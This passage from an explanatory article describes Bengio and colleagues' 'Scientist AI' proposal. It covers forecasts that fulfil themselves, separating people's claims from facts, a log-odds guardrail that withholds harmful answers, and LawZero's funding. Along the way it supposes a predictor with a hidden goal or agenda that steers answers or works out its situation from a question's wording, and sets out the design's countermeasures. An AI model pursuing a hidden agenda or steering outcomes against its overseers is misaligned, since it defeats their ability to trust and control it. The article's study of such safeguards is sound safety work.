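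P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. A hidden goal could therefore influence the answer to a contradictory question, so the engineers would reject such questions, along with extremely improbable ones.

People could also ask the system to assume that its answer has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it at once. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea in the form of a question. It is in tension with the rule against improbable questions, because if people always read the system's answers, the assumption contradicts the system's evidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem because their system really hides some answers.

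The Scientist AI would have no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-running plan harder to maintain. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, so the paper suggests leaving out any mention of the AI. The system would also favour simple theories, and the paper predicts that a hidden agenda would need so many extra instructions that a theory containing one would be very improbable to begin with. This argument is weaker if the theory already describes scheming people in detail, because an agenda could reuse that description instead of being written from scratch.

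### Who chooses between forecasts?

Bengio and colleagues deal more directly with self-fulfilling prophecies in their 2026 version of the design. They make the published forecast part of the question. In the bank example where depositors panic at 0.5, engineers would ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes some number q. The predictor answers 0.40 for any q below 0.5, and 0.98 for the rest. Separate software then looks for a forecast that satisfies:

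q = Q(run | newspaper publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's answer. It finds 0.40 and 0.98, and a rule that people have written and checked can select 0.40 because it leads to fewer runs. If no forecast confirms itself, the software can publish the one that comes closest.

The part of this system that chooses a forecast because of its effects is code that people can read. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, as in the malaria district.

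The predictor still has to learn how publishing a forecast affects the outcome, and it can't learn this from an archive of unpublished forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a published prediction affects the outcome, then adding the results to the data. This would supply some of the evidence missing from the petrol archive. It wouldn't reward the predictor for steering the outcome, because each question includes the published number as a given.

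Bengio and colleagues also change how the predictor learns from text. If an official said that there was plenty of petrol, the data would record only that the official said so. Whether there was plenty of petrol is a separate unknown, which the predictor has to consider when explaining why the official said it. The town can then ask about the petrol itself, whereas a base model might continue the official's soothing statement. But in many fields nearly all the data consists of people's claims, and Bengio and colleagues can only assume that the predictor will learn to separate the facts from them. They propose testing this, for instance by checking that its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

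### What the guardrail has to catch

The software withholds an answer if giving it is predicted to raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more, compared with saying nothing. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm.

Small increases in the probability of harm can add up over many answers. Suppose a harm starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.05. If the effects add, the log-odds rise from about −4.6 to 0.4 and the probability reaches 60 per cent, although each answer looked almost harmless. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that engineers need to check the whole series of answers as well as each one. Their rule also treats silence as the safe choice. Withholding a flood warning is plainly not safe, and they acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

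The safety argument covers only one predictor. It leaves open whether the result still holds when several interact, so the problem of the two newspapers remains. The argument is also theoretical. It describes what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

*AI Safety* treats the predictor as one part of a larger system in which other checks independently verify an AI agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning existing language models as guardrails first and training a Scientist AI from scratch later. The early versions could therefore inherit the human drives and habits that the full design is meant to avoid.

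According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026 that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In November 2026, *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.
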